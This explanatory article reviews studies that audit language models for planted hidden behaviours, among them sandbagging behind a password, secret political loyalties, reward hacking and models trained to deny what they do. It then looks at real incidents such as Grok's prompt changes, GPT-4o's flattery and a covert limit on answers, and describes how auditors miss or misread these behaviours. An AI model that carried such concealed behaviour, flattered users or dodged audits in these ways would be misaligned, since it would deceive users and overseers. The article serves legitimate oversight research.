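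The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another AI model marked the audit a success if any of the ten was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The most useful additions were three techniques that break the usual form of a conversation. The auditor can give the model raw text to continue, with no user or assistant in it, have the model write the user's next message, or write the first few words of the model's reply and let it carry on. These techniques made no difference when the agent used them by itself (34.5 to 35.0%), but they helped a lot when a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

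| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text to continue, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's message, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Auditor starts the model's reply, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Reports from a general-purpose automated audit | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three bulk techniques count as black-box, but consumer chatbots generally don't offer them, so 35.5% is a better estimate of what someone with only a chat window could achieve. Even that may be too high, because the agent could write system prompts, which users of a finished product usually can't.

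The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers shows why the unusual techniques can work. The agent rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. If an auditor could get a retailer's assistant to write shoppers' messages, the same method might reveal that it favours Norvane only for shoppers with a wedding list.

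### Success depends on the training

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from example conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, and others from documents that described the behaviour. The researchers also used a weaker and a stronger method of training the models not to confess.

The models that had learned from documents were much easier to audit. Averaged across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On those hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

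The 58.0% for raw text is also an average of very different results. The success rate was 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the two trained on conversations. Models that have read descriptions of their own behaviour tend to write similar descriptions when they continue a piece of text. A developer who steers a model with example answers or ratings gives it no such descriptions, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to that kind of steering.

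### Why tools that read internals did poorly

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five ways of reading or altering a model's internal activity. One was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into features that people can interpret. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models with stronger training against confession.

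The tools often provided relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The attempt to make models more honest led them to admit to misbehaviour they didn't exhibit, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

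The result is compatible with the success of the three human teams with deeper access. Those teams could search the training data, which the AuditBench agent could not. The agent also ran on a fairly small model that newer ones have since surpassed, and a stronger agent might get more out of the same tools than it did. Still, the comparison shows that access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better audit.

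### Ten guesses and no clean models

All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent had to submit ten guesses about each. Reporting that a model was clean would always have been wrong, and the agent lost nothing by making nine wrong guesses. If each successful audit contained one right guess, only about 6% of the agent's guesses were true even with the best tool. AuditBench is useful for comparing tools, but its success rates can't be read as the chance that an accusation is correct.

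Some successes may also come mostly from guessing. An agent that always listed flattery, self-promotion and agreeing with mistaken users among its ten guesses would be right about 3 of the 14 behaviours, or 21%, without asking any questions. These are common worries about chatbots, so an experienced auditor would probably list them.

Sheshadri and colleagues also planted a behaviour by accident. They scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unintended behaviours and found that some models, after finishing an answer, went on to write a made-up reply from the user. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, nearly all from models with the stronger training against confession. The cause was that about 11% of the training pairs mistakenly used a user's message as the text the model should produce. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the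 worst-affected model, the rate in a targeted test fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

An auditor who found this habit in a company's product could easily build a theory around it, because it is strange, specific and repeatable. The people who trained the models had a complete record of what they meant to plant, but still needed a systematic search to notice it.

### A game with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include clean models. Sandbagging is when a model hides how capable it is, for example by giving wrong answers in a safety test. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three performed as well as they could, but the red team was allowed to give them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then spent a combined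 160 hours trying to tell which models were sandbagging.

| Actual model | Called a sandbagger | Called clean |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagger | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | 3 | 0 |

In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use detectors trained on the models' internal activity. It got one model out of five right. It was more likely to accuse a model without the planted behaviour than one with it, so by Bayes' rule an accusation should have slightly lowered suspicion. Five models are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the red team was trying to cause this confusion. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, black-box methods had mostly worked.

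Taylor and colleagues blame the failure on relying too much on transcripts and prompting, because the distracting habits made innocent results look suspicious. Commercial models also have many odd habits that nobody planted, such as ChatGPT's goblins, so an auditor who treats oddity as a sign of wrongdoing will find something suspicious in almost any of them.

In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. After training on one correct worked example, both sandbagging models recovered their full performance. The team caught the one it had missed, but its overall score only rose to two out of five, because extra training sometimes improves an honest model too. Outsiders with black-box access can't train the model.

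### A loyalty that appears only under narrow conditions

The planted behaviours in AuditBench include many that a curious user might run into. Lamerton and Roger tested a much narrower one. Their models encouraged harmful action on behalf of one politician, but only when the user had extreme views and wanted to act on them in that politician's favour. With anyone else, the models behaved like normal assistants. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of conversations written to meet the condition. An auditor sending general questions would almost never see it, because those questions rarely meet the condition.

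Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor would need to know in advance. They defined five levels of knowledge and applied five fixed tests at each, such as asking the model directly or starting its reply for it. They ran each test 30 times on each model.

| What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any test on the main models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
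| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Secret loyalties exist, and when this one appears | 0% |
| Secret loyalties exist, and who benefits from this one | 17% |
| Both when it appears and who benefits | 33% |

The third row is the most surprising, because an auditor who knew that the loyalty depended on extreme users still found nothing without the politician's name. With the name, even the best test worked only 17% of the time, and most of the tests found nothing on most of the models. The five tests together produced 150 answers for each model and level, so a zero is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 2%.

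Checking by hand lowered the rates. An AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers confirmed only 71. Leading questions can produce false admissions, so an answer counted only if it named the right politician, condition and behaviour.

### Loyal-looking answers from models with no loyalty

Under this strict rule, the original models, which had no planted loyalty, scored 0% on every fixed test. But when an automated auditor improvised whole conversations, the smallest original model produced loyal-looking outputs at a rate of 70%, compared with 40% for its loyal version.

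The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. To pass a fixed test, the model had to reveal or act out a specific secret. The improvised conversations tested whether the model would help a frustrated user with extreme plans. A small model with weak safeguards may well help such a user regardless of who would benefit.

Swapping in other politicians can distinguish real loyalty from this kind of compliance. For the kettle shop, a tester would ask the assistant whether Norvane is worth the extra money, then ask the same about four similar brands. A yes to Norvane alone would show that the brand name affects the answer, while a yes to all five would show a general preference for expensive kettles.

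In the fixed tests, the swap gave rates of 18% for the favoured politician and 4 to 8% for the others, but each rate came from only 50 answers. The true rate could be between about 10% and 31% for the favoured politician, and as high as about 19% for one of the others. The result was much clearer in a set of conversations written for the purpose, where the loyalty appeared in at most 1 in 100 conversations about other politicians.

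The swap is better for confirming a suspicion than for generating one. When the automated auditor knew the politician but not the condition, it found no meaningful difference between the favoured politician and the rest. An auditor who knew neither would have to search through combinations, and testing 50 possible beneficiaries under 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations. Some pairs with no planted behaviour would also stand out by chance and need retesting.

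Even a successful swap can suggest the wrong purpose. A version of the model that the researchers trained for comparison learned the loyalty less precisely. It acted on behalf of the intended politician in 77% of suitable conversations, but also for other politicians in 19%, mostly those from a similar part of the political spectrum. It favoured one of these others in 9 of 17 conversations and another in none of 11. An auditor who saw these results might reasonably conclude that the developer supported a political camp, although the researchers had meant to plant loyalty to one person.

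People who can read the training data have an easier task. Lamerton and Roger asked a small AI model to rate random training conversations by how worrying they looked. Even when planted examples made up only about 3% of the data, one of the three worst-rated conversations was planted. Three conversations is a tiny sample, but a single suspicious document is enough to start an internal investigation.

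### Experts who followed a hidden lean

Unlike the auditors in these games, most people who use an AI model are trying to get their work done, not looking for planted behaviour. An experiment published in October 2026 tested what happens to these users when somebody secretly steers the model.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using the coding agent Claude Code to analyse whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. The analysis required four decisions on which experts could reasonably differ. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the example of whether to measure success by crop per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost.

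In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers flipped a coin for each decision to choose which option the agent would favour, and put the result in a hidden system prompt. The prompt also told the agent to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The participants didn't know about any of this.

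The experts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A coin flip had set the agent's position, so shared taste can't explain the result. The agent's lean also added 53 percentage points to the rate at which participants abandoned a side they had already taken.

The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's lean on that question shifted the answers by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the assigned leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers hadn't planned this second analysis, so it deserves less weight. The result is plausible, though, because a programme that raises the yield per hectare can still look like a failure once someone counts the costs.

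Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) contrasts this with the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an agent.

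The 15% figure doesn't measure how many people suspected a lean, because someone could notice the agent's preference, agree with it and see no reason to mention it. But the participants had very little to notice. Each option was defensible and each argument was honest, so there were no false statements to catch. The researchers could see the lean by comparing people whose agents had been assigned opposite sides, but each participant worked with only one agent and couldn't make that comparison.

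A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a company isn't steering its model. If customers rarely notice a well-argued bias, they will complain about as rarely whether or not the bias is deliberate. A customer who wants to check for bias could ask the assistant to argue for the other option, or ask another company's model the same question.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Cornelißen points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This matters little for an effect as large as the 86%, but more for the borderline results. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the task was fairly low-stakes and had little to do with anyone's values. Lasser suspects that people are harder to influence when a decision matters to them or when the agent's lean goes against their own biases. An agent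 arguing for a political party might well meet more resistance than one arguing for crop per hectare.

### From planted behaviour to real developers

Steering by a real company could be easier to find than the behaviours in these experiments. The researchers mostly trained their models to deny what they were doing, and some researchers set out to defeat the auditors. A retailer that wants to sell more Norvane kettles has little reason to do either, and may just add a line to the system prompt. It also needs the behaviour to reach many customers, so it can't make the behaviour depend on a condition as rare as the one Lamerton and Roger used. Taylor and colleagues add that when a model is trained directly to underperform, auditors have no reasoning about the plan to read. A model that worked out its own strategy might leave such reasoning, though it might also adapt to avoid being caught.

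Real steering may also be harder to find than planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model. A company that steers its model through thousands of choices about data and raters would spread the effect more widely. Lamerton and Roger think a well-funded attacker could make a secret loyalty more reliable than theirs. Real products also change during an audit, and the provider can see who is asking and treat auditors differently.

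Finally, the auditors in these games usually started with a great deal of help. Most knew that somebody had probably planted a behaviour, and in AuditBench every model had one. The agent only had to name the behaviour to succeed. An outsider who correctly reports that a retailer's assistant favours Norvane has also named a behaviour, but still has to find out whether anyone chose it.

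## Incidents in which the developer later gave the cause

Companies sometimes explain the cause of a model's behavior themselves, usually after a public outcry, and people can then check their guesses against the company's account. Such an account is less reliable than an experimenter's records, because the company has an interest in how the incident is seen. But it often contains dates, instructions and training details that nobody outside the company could have known. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained four incidents involving its chatbot Grok between February and July 2025.

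### Grok and the critics of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, Grok named Elon Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, the social network that Musk owns. Its answers soon became milder. xAI admitted that a change to the system prompt had led Grok to ignore sources accusing the two men of spreading false information. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI also said that the employee had previously worked at OpenAI.

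Anyone who suspected that Grok had an instruction protecting Musk was right that the instruction existed and that someone had added it deliberately. The employee's purpose is less clear. They may have wanted to please Musk, or may have thought that Grok was repeating a lazy answer, and could have written the same line for either reason. The employee's job at OpenAI doesn't help to decide between these motives, though mentioning it makes xAI seem somewhat less responsible for the instruction.

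The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok stayed more guarded even after the instruction was removed. In tests that April, it no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI also used fine-tuning or adjusted the probabilities of certain outputs. A routine model update or a change in what Grok found on the web could also have had this effect. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for more transparency about such mechanisms.

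### The replies about South Africa

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about other things, including how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a picture of a dog. When users pointed out that this was off topic, Grok posted an apology and immediately returned to the subject. Aric Toler of the New York Times documented the replies first, and CNBC reproduced them.

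The best clue to the cause was that the replies had nothing to do with the questions. A bias learned in training normally shows only when a question touches the subject. Search results were also an unlikely cause, because a search for a baseball player's salary returns pages about baseball. But a badly written line in a system prompt can affect every reply, whatever the question. The timing also fitted a prompt change, which a company can make and reverse quickly. The replies started overnight and, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, stopped after a few hours. A newly trained model could also appear overnight, but it would be odd for it to differ from the old one mainly in how often it mentioned South Africa. Outsiders couldn't rule out a direct change to the model's internal activity, which can also push one subject into everything a model writes, but a prompt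 is much easier to change.

Two days later, xAI confirmed the guess. It said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. If whoever made the change wanted that response only when people asked about the topic, the off-topic replies were a bug in a deliberate instruction. Someone trying to influence opinion quietly is unlikely to have wanted the response to appear in answers about baseball statistics.

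Grok's explanations contradicted each other. When CNBC asked whether its makers had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok answered no. In other replies, it claimed to have instructions to treat the genocide as real and the song "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci posted a text that Grok had presented as its temporary prompt. The admissions were right, at least in outline, but nobody could have determined that from the replies alone. Users had been telling Grok that it kept returning to one subject, and a secret instruction is an obvious explanation for a model to give, whether or not its context contains one. The admissions would have been better evidence if several people had independently obtained the same wording in fresh conversations.

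xAI left the most interesting questions open. Engadget noted that the company didn't say what had happened to the people involved, and heise online that it didn't explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access to the prompt. The Decoder saw Musk's apparent political direction behind the replies, and Musk had indeed repeatedly stoked debate about the same claims. The choice of subject makes it more likely that the author shared Musk's views or wanted to please him, but someone who wanted to embarrass him might have chosen it too. The word "unauthorized" doesn't narrow the field much either. It means that the author got around xAI's review process, which a senior person could do at least as easily as a junior one.

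On May 15, Grok also questioned whether six million Jews were killed in the Holocaust and said someone might have manipulated the figure for political reasons. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the South Africa prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". But the evidence for that wording seems to be Grok's own description of its prompt, and the South Africa replies had stopped the day before. As of May 19, xAI hadn't said whether the two incidents were connected.

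### Three explanations for the antisemitic posts

xAI responded to the May incident by publishing Grok's prompts, so outsiders had more to go on in July. Over the weekend of July 5, the company added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. On Tuesday, July 8, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", produced a barrage of antisemitic stereotypes about a Jewish surname and recommended Hitler as the person to deal with the supposed problem. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from the weekend update. xAI removed the line that same Tuesday.

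When xAI apologised on July 12, it gave a different cause. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the code around Grok at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. xAI's staff then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones changed the behaviour. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines they blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reply "just like a human". The third told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which would make it sound like a neo-Nazi when it replied to neo-Nazi posts.

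The timing supports this account. The public line had been in place since Sunday, while the posts came on Tuesday, after Monday night's code update. xAI said the old instructions were active for 16 hours, so until about 3 pm on Tuesday, and Michigan Public had already reported that Grok stopped giving public text answers by that afternoon. So outsiders were right that instructions had caused the behaviour but probably wrong about which ones. The line they could see may still have contributed, but xAI removed it on the same day it disabled Grok's replies, so nobody outside the company could observe its effect separately.

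Musk gave two other explanations. On July 9, he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which fits an instruction to match other people's tone. On July 12, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Most likely both the prompt and the model mattered, since an instruction to match a thread's tone leads to praise for Hitler only if training hasn't made the model refuse. xAI could test this by giving the old instructions to a different model.

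It is very unlikely that anyone at xAI wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler. But somebody chose the tone of the old instructions when writing them, even if they were later restored by accident. Musk had also publicly accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* concludes that the affair stemmed from Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model. His public statements are decent evidence of that general aim, but they don't show that he wrote or approved the three lines.

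### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

xAI introduced Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and requesting a one-word answer. On the first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Its visible reasoning stated that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", according to Fast Company Middle East.

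Observers had better evidence here than in the other Grok cases because the product displayed Grok's searches. A displayed search of Musk's account records what the system did, while a model's stated reason may be a guess. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok's logs showed searches for Musk's views when users asked about abortion or the First Amendment, but not when someone asked a useful control question about the best type of mango.

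Grok's prompt didn't appear to mention Musk, though it was natural to conclude that xAI had told Grok to follow him. A user in the forum thread *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions* quoted an instruction for Grok to find sources that represent "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions and to assume that media viewpoints are biased. The user wondered whether Grok was misreading "stakeholders".

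xAI also described a misunderstanding, though a different one. In the statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company explains that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. Knowing that xAI had built it, the model then looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that xAI called this undesirable and promised a fix to the underlying model. The promise suggests that the habit came at least partly from training. Whether anyone had rewarded deference to Musk during that training is unknown.

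In the same statement, the developer explained why Grok 4 sometimes answered "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. The model had searched the internet and found a viral meme about the earlier posts. An observer would naturally have taken the answer for a relapse.

### Deliberate training with unwanted results

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app generated images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup (2024). Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, reports that critics called the company "woke". Eastern Mirror (2024) quotes Musk accusing Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming".

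In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users all over the world might ask for, say, a picture of someone walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Critics were therefore right that someone at Google had decided to make the images more diverse, but wrong to treat the strangest results as the goal. Google's decision to pause the feature is only weak evidence for its explanation, since a company that had wanted those results might also have paused it after such an outcry.

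On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* named a change in the system prompt as a possible cause. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, called the model's behavior manipulation.

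OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave a fuller account. OpenAI had trained the update with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

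People at OpenAI chose to reward answers that users liked, but nobody there seems to have chosen flattery, which the company's published rules for model behaviour discourage. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Critics who saw a company chasing its users' approval were close to the truth, but there is no evidence here of the plan that the word "manipulation" implies.

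OpenAI reduced the flattery by editing the system prompt late that Sunday night, then restored the old model over the next two days. Because a new instruction can suppress behavior that came from training, the improvement after the edit did not show that the old prompt had caused the problem.

A year later, one such instruction revealed a habit before OpenAI had explained it. Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told its coding agent Codex never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Companies have little reason to forbid something their model never does, so the instruction suggested that the model had been doing this. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, assumed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops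 a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026), and he was right.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblin mentions in stages. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses. An outsider could have noticed this by asking the same questions under each personality. The next step, which required access to the training data, was to compare answers containing the creature words with answers to the same tasks that lacked them. The reward for nerdiness favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2% of datasets.

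The habit then spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training examples. GPT-5.5, which started training before OpenAI found the cause, never offered that personality but mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. Someone testing only GPT-5.5 could not have traced the habit to the Nerdy personality.

### Complaints that Claude had got worse

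In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained about its work. I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) lists "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions". Some users accused Anthropic of degrading the model on purpose to save money. Willison (2025) notes that the company addressed this accusation directly.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) attributed the decline to bugs. One affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and grew worse from August 29. Another affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic later described three bugs and wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". If this is right, users correctly noticed a difference but wrongly inferred that Anthropic had decided to reduce quality and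 had a purpose in doing so.

Their mistake was understandable. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, and one of the bugs sent requests to the wrong servers, so the problem was intermittent and affected some users more than others. Rationing at busy times would look much the same. Regular equality tests might have confirmed the change sooner, but they couldn't have shown whether a bug or cost-cutting caused it.

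Users made similar complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The analysis found that Claude had begun to read fewer files before editing code, and linked this to a drop in reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning from users but had not reduced it. He acknowledged that the company had lowered the default effort level, and said users had complained that the tool used too many tokens.

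On April 23, Anthropic published a longer explanation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It describes three changes:

| Change | Intended result | What went wrong | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users wanted the better answers back | March 4 to April 7 |
| Old reasoning cleared once from idle sessions | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug cleared it on every later turn | March 26 to April 10 |
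| A 25-word limit on text between tool calls | Less wordy output | One coding test showed a 3% drop | April 16 to 20 |

The users' one complaint had three causes: a trade-off that Anthropic accepted, a bug, and a side effect that its tests had missed. Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. Whether the trade-off is consistent with that claim depends on what counts as intentional degradation. Anthropic made medium effort the default even though its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at that setting, but it announced the change in the product and let Claude Code users switch back.

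*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many customers still suspected a shortage of computing power. Anthropic said that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but insisted that the faults had specific technical causes. Lower effort shortens waits, makes users' allowances last longer and saves Anthropic computation, so we can't infer from the decision alone which of these mattered most. The decline in the log analysis also began in late February, before the first change in the table. Cherny had mentioned an early February update that let the model decide how much to reason, which might explain why the decline began before that change.

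### Hidden switching and hidden weakening

When ChatGPT customers complained about secret model switching in September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it was using a router. The router was clearly deliberate, so only its purpose was in dispute. OpenAI said it was meant to provide extra care for people in distress. The router sent messages to reasoning models, which usually cost more to run, and this slightly favours OpenAI's explanation over cost-cutting. A tester could have gathered more evidence by sending emotional and unemotional messages of the same length. If the router switched models mainly for the emotional ones, cost alone would be a poor explanation.

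In June 2026, Anthropic weakened some of a model's answers and designed the change so that users wouldn't notice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, a safety disclosure document. If the model detected a request related to frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, it would give less effective help without saying so. The passage quoted in Willison (2026) lists possible methods, including changes to the prompt and steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activity. Anthropic expected the change to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

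People learned of this from the document on the day of the release, and would have had great difficulty learning it from the answers. At a rate of 0.03%, a tester who sent 1,000 ordinary messages would have had a 26% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once, and would then have needed an unweakened answer to compare with the weakened one. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* later had a request visibly passed to the weaker Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a research paper. Opus 4.8 did the work so well that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notification.

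People still disputed Anthropic's motive after it stated the safeguard's purpose in writing. The system card stated that the safeguard "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms", which ban using Claude to build competing models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that secrecy also deprives attackers of feedback when they try to get around a safeguard, but asks why Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity safeguards too. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research and that the policy would increase the imbalance of power. The safeguard would make sense whether Anthropic was worried about reckless rivals or protecting its lead.

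Anthropic quickly apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". According to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic had updated the safeguard and its description by June 11. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice.

### Comparing the guesses with the companies' accounts

The table scores the most common outside guesses in each case against what the company later said.

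| Case | Difference | Mechanism | Decision | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on Musk and Trump | Right | Right, but some softening outlasted the prompt | Right | Unresolved |
| Grok on South Africa | Right | Right | Right, author unknown | Unresolved |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Right | Right about instructions, probably wrong about the line | Someone wrote the lines, but xAI calls their return an accident | Unresolved |
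| Grok's searches for Musk | Right | Right about the search | xAI denies it | None, by xAI's account |
| Gemini's images | Right | Right in outline | Right about diversity, wrong about history | Disputed |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Right | Wrong, if they blamed the prompt | OpenAI chose the reward but not the flattery | Disputed |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Right | No common guess | No common guess | No common guess |
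| Claude in 2025 | Right | No common guess | Wrong | Wrong |
| OpenAI's router | Right | Right | Right | Disputed |
| Claude Code in 2026 | Right | Partly right | Right about the effort cut | Disputed |
| Claude Fable 5 | Learned from the document | Learned from the document | Learned from the document | Stated, but disputed |

The guesses in the first column are all correct largely because of how the cases were chosen. The table includes only incidents that developers explained, which leaves out most false alarms, since a company has no cause to give when users complain but nothing has changed. It also leaves out milder steering, because customers who don't notice a slant won't demand an explanation for it.

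Companies may also be more willing to explain accidents than deliberate changes. Suppose that half of all incidents are accidents, and that companies explain 60% of the accidents but only 10% of the deliberate changes. Then about 86% of the published explanations will describe accidents. Someone who used that figure as the prior probability in the next case would put the chance of a deliberate change at 14% instead of 50%.

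### How far to believe a company

A denial is weak evidence because a company would usually issue one whether or not it was true. In April 2026, Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Less than seven weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5 with the hidden safeguard. Anthropic could reply that a safeguard is different from degradation, but the general denial would still have misled anyone who relied on it to rule out deliberate weakening.

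Admissions that embarrass a company deserve more weight. OpenAI had no need to reveal that its testers had felt uneasy about GPT-4o, and the detail makes the company look worse. xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change deserves less weight. xAI gave it twice in three months without publicly identifying anyone or giving a motive, so although it may be true, outsiders have little to check.

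First statements also tend to be less complete than later ones. Anthropic wrote in its September 2025 log that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) later gave a peak of 16%, and an unofficial copy of the company's full account, Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), reports that misrouting affected about 30% of Claude Code users. These figures can be consistent with the log, because the share of requests affected can be low on average but high at its peak, and a user who sends many requests is more likely to have at least one misrouted. But someone who read only the log would have thought the complaints were exaggerated.

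Explanations are most useful when outsiders can test them. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, so anyone can run the agent both ways and compare how often it mentions creatures. This tests what the instruction does, but not how the habit of mentioning creatures arose in training.

Sometimes the developer isn't sure of the cause either. OpenAI said only that each of several changes to GPT-4o "may have played a part", and called this an early assessment. To measure each change's effect, it would have had to retrain the model without some of them.

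## Documents, inspection and laws that turn on intent

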